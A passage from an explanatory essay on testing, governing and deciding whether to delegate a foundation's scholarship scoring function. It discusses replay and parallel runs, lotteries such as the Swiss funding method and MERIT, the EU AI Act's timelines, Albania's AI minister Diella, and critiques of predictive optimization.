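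None of this tests the decision to add the scores. B looks weak in every column, yet wins a scholarship when the formula multiplies gain by need. The trustees should run the analysis with both functions. A larger programme could report, for instance, that 430 of its 500 winners would win under at least 95 percent of plausible weightings, and then have people read the other 70 files.

### Replay, simulation and a parallel run

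Next, the foundation can apply the function to its past rounds. Suppose the foundation has awarded 20 scholarships in ten years, and the function would have given 13 of them to the same people. For the other seven, the trustees should read the files of the seven students they chose and the seven the function would have chosen instead. Some differences will come from a blank field or a misread income, and others from something an interviewer noticed that isn't in the data.

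A replay doesn't show which choices were better, because the foundation never sees the same student both with and without a scholarship. The foundation also shouldn't count agreement with past decisions as success, because a function that copied them all would copy the bad ones too.

Simulation lets the trustees test the function on applicants they haven't had yet. They could double the number of applicants, or cut every family's income by a third to imitate a recession. The income cut would push more families below $10,000, where the need scale stops at 100, so the function would treat a family on $9,000 and a family on nothing as equally needy. But a simulation covers only the behaviour its designers include. The simulations of the new lung weights, for example, left out whether staff would follow the list.

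The last test before handover is to run the function alongside the committee for at least one full round. The committee decides as usual and doesn't see the scores until it has finished, since people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. This is the only test that uses current files, with their real gaps and late documents. It also shows how often staff would want to overrule the function, and why.

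A small test can find no errors even when the function makes them. If the function mishandled one file in ten, a reviewer who checked 30 files would still find nothing wrong about 4 percent of the time. So 30 clean files are good evidence against an error rate above 10 percent, but weak evidence against a rate of 5 percent.

### Conditions for stopping

Before the trustees start using the function, they should write down what would make them suspend it, while nobody has a result to defend. A large programme might suspend its function if appeals overturn more than one award in twenty, or if a group's share of awards falls by half from one year to the next. With two awards a year, the foundation has too few for such rates to be meaningful, so it should suspend the function after a single serious mistake.

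The warning signs have to appear soon enough to act on. The foundation cares about graduation after five years, but four more rounds could go wrong while it waits for that result. The two-month check proposed for the new lung weights had the same problem. Someone also needs the authority to stop the function without calling a meeting, and the committee needs to stay in practice so that it can take over.

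### Near-ties and drawing lots

With equal weights, D beats A by only 1.7 points. If each of the three scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of about 4.1. Without other information, the chance that D is really the better applicant is about 66 percent. Publishing a ranking with D second and A third makes their order look much more certain than it is.

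The Swiss National Science Foundation decides such cases by lot. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviewers agree poorly with one another, particularly about proposals near the line between funding and rejection. The paper's statistical model estimates each proposal's expected rank (its average place after allowing for uncertainty in the reviews) and an interval of plausible ranks. If there is money for k proposals, the k-th best expected rank becomes a provisional funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. It then draws lots in public to allocate the remaining money among the rest.

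*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reports that many funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, set a minimum standard and draw lots among all the proposals that meet it. A funder can then reject an outstanding proposal and fund a clearly worse one, because both met the standard.

Goldberg and colleagues propose an algorithm called MERIT, which needs only an interval of possible quality for each proposal. If one interval lies wholly above another, the first proposal is better. If they overlap, either could be. MERIT chooses each proposal's probability of funding, pᵢ, to achieve

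max over p of min over σ of Σ pᵢ × [σ(i) ≤ k]

where σ is any ranking that the intervals allow, and the bracket equals 1 if proposal i is truly among the best k and 0 otherwise. In words, MERIT maximises the number of truly top proposals that the funder can expect to choose in the worst case. Suppose there is money for one of three proposals and all three intervals overlap. A funder who simply picks one might pick wrongly, so the guarantee is zero. An equal lottery guarantees a one-third chance of picking the best.

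There are too many possible rankings to check one by one, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the best lottery against them. It then searches for a ranking under which that lottery would do worse than under any ranking on the list. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and repeats the process until it finds no such ranking. A final adjustment ensures that the funder never rejects a proposal while funding another whose interval lies entirely below the rejected proposal's. The whole procedure takes under five minutes on an ordinary laptop for more than 10,000 candidates.

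Goldberg and colleagues compared MERIT with the other methods in theory and on synthetic data based on real reviews.

| Property | MERIT | Swiss method | Lottery above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible worst-case guarantee | Yes | No | No |
| A tiny change to one proposal can turn a lottery among everyone into a fixed choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| An extra grant can lower some proposal's chances | Yes | Yes | Yes |

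The last row is awkward to explain to applicants. Two proposals may share an even lottery for one grant. If a second grant becomes available, the better-placed proposal may be certain to win, while the other competes with two more proposals for the remaining grant, so its chance falls from a half to a third. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can both avoid this in every case and keep the best worst-case guarantee.

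MERIT did about as well as the other methods on average quality under a standard model of reviewers' errors, and much better in the worst case. The second result is unsurprising because MERIT is designed to maximise worst-case quality.

The strongest objection to all these lotteries is that they throw away information. A is probably worse than D, so a coin toss between them would lower the winner's expected merit by about 0.8 points. Goldberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a funder trusts a full probability model of its reviews, some fixed choice is always at least as good on average as any lottery. This counts against the Swiss method, which uses such a model but still draws lots. Goldberg and colleagues defend MERIT on the grounds that funders seldom have a model they can trust.

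The objection applies to MERIT too, because MERIT uses only the order of the intervals. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that a funder could build intervals from several valid ways of combining criteria. Under the trustees' order of weights, the totals run from 50 to 90 for A, from 25 to 70 for C and from about 67 to 80 for D, while B always gets 64. MERIT would give D a scholarship and B nothing, and the intervals give no reason to prefer A to C for the other scholarship. Yet C wins a scholarship under only 4 percent of those weightings, and B under 30 percent. MERIT guards against A and C both being better than D, which the intervals allow but no single set of weights in the trustees' order produces.

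The foundation would do better to draw one set of weights at random from those the trustees accept, and use it to make the awards. D would then be certain to win, and A, B and C would have chances of 66, 30 and 4 percent. The winners and losers of any lottery differ only by luck, so the foundation could also compare them later to learn what a scholarship achieves. That benefit may justify the loss of 0.8 points.

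### Who owns the definition

A function that passes these tests still needs someone responsible for it. At the foundation, that should be the trustees, not the programmer or a software supplier. Before applications open, they should publish the criteria, the measures, the endpoints of each scale, the weights and the rule for ties. Publishing these makes the rule easier to game, but it also lets applicants check the arithmetic and critics point out what is missing.

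Only a named person or body should be able to change the function, and only between rounds, with a dated note of what changed and why. The same rule should cover updates to any model that predicts one of the scores.

Appeals should go to someone with the power to change the result. An applicant whose income was entered wrongly needs a correction and a new score. If an applicant's family has crippling debts, which the measures leave out, the trustees must decide whether to make an exception or to count debts for everybody. They can change the measures for the next round, but it would be unfair to do so quietly for only the applicant who complained. The published rule should lapse on a set date unless the trustees renew it. The liver score kept its five-year limit long after patients had objected to it, partly because nobody was required to reconsider it.

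### What European law requires

Some of these precautions will become compulsory in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they screen or rank job applicants, decide admission to schools and universities, or help public bodies decide who gets essential benefits. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, examine the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic record-keeping, test accuracy, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. Employers and agencies that use such a system must assign oversight to competent people, and public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

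These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring, education and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act regulates how an institution builds and supervises a system, but it does not require anyone to publish the weights or show that they are right. It also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A points sheet like Michigan's would therefore probably fall outside the Act, while a model that predicts who will graduate could fall within it, even if the trade-offs are the same in both.

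### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella to his cabinet. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders for private companies, and Rama said this would make tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use government services online.

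The Albanian government does not appear to have published the criteria or weights that Diella would use to judge a bid. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* reported that it was unclear what human oversight there would be. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* noted that details of the software were not public. IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that nobody outside the government knew whether Diella had been trained as an independent system.

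Meanwhile, prosecutors opened a case against senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. In August 2026 the investigation was continuing, none of the accused had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that, a year after the announcement, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear and nobody had been named as legally responsible for it.

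By November 2026 the government was describing something much more modest. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported on 17 November that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, Rama says that people will be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes AI that analyses risk, prepares documents and keeps a file on each business. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that humans will still make the decisions.

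So there is no evidence that Diella has awarded a contract, and we can't judge from its record whether a machine would do so honestly. The retreat is an improvement, since a bidder can challenge a process that people can check. But better software would not have fixed the original plan, because people still have to decide how much price counts against quality and experience, and write the specification for each tender. An official can use those choices to favor a particular firm, and the program will then apply them impartially. This makes it more important to know who controls the function, as the charges against the agency's leaders show.

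MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* points out that the AI Act does not yet bind Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030. Even if Albania joins, the Act's rules for high-risk systems might not apply to procurement, because its list of high-risk uses does not mention awarding contracts to companies.

### Whether to delegate at all

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that some systems have faults that careful testing cannot fix. They criticize the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. They examined eight such uses and found the same faults in each. Predicting an outcome doesn't show how to improve it. The predicted outcome differs from what the institution cares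 about, the population changes, and accuracy varies between groups. Individual lives are hard to predict, people game the measures, and people can't effectively contest decisions made against them. They argue that redesign won't easily remove these faults and that developers should have to show that their systems are not harmful.

Defenders of such systems reply that human decisions have the same faults, only unstated. A judge who jails a defendant is also predicting from a proxy, such as the criminal record, and nobody can test the judge on a thousand cases beforehand. Good evidence supports part of this reply. The clinicians and admissions staff in Dawes's work predicted less accurately than an equally weighted sum, and Kleinberg and colleagues found in their study of American judges that crime could be reduced without jailing more people.

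But the reply compares machines only with unaided judgment. An institution could also give its staff a published points sheet, draw lots among everyone who qualifies, or spend the money on more places. Human errors also do different damage from a program's. If one assessor in twenty misreads amputation as an absence of foot problems, most amputees still get a fair assessment and a second opinion may help the rest, whereas a program with the same fault misreads every such case.

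Much of the objection does not apply to the foundation's function. Achievement and need describe an applicant's past and present, and counting them is no more a prediction than Michigan's points for residence were. Expected gain, however, depends on a forecast of how a particular student will do with and without the money. The New York experiment with reminders showed how noisy such estimates are, even with data from tens of thousands of students. The foundation should not give its forecasts of gain half the weight unless it can show that they are more accurate than a simple guess.

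Wang and colleagues are right about who should bear the burden of proof, particularly where a mistake deprives someone of their liberty or home and an appeal would come too late. The foundation's risks are smaller, so it could reasonably let a program add up the scores and settle the clear cases, while people check the facts, read the borderline files and hear appeals.
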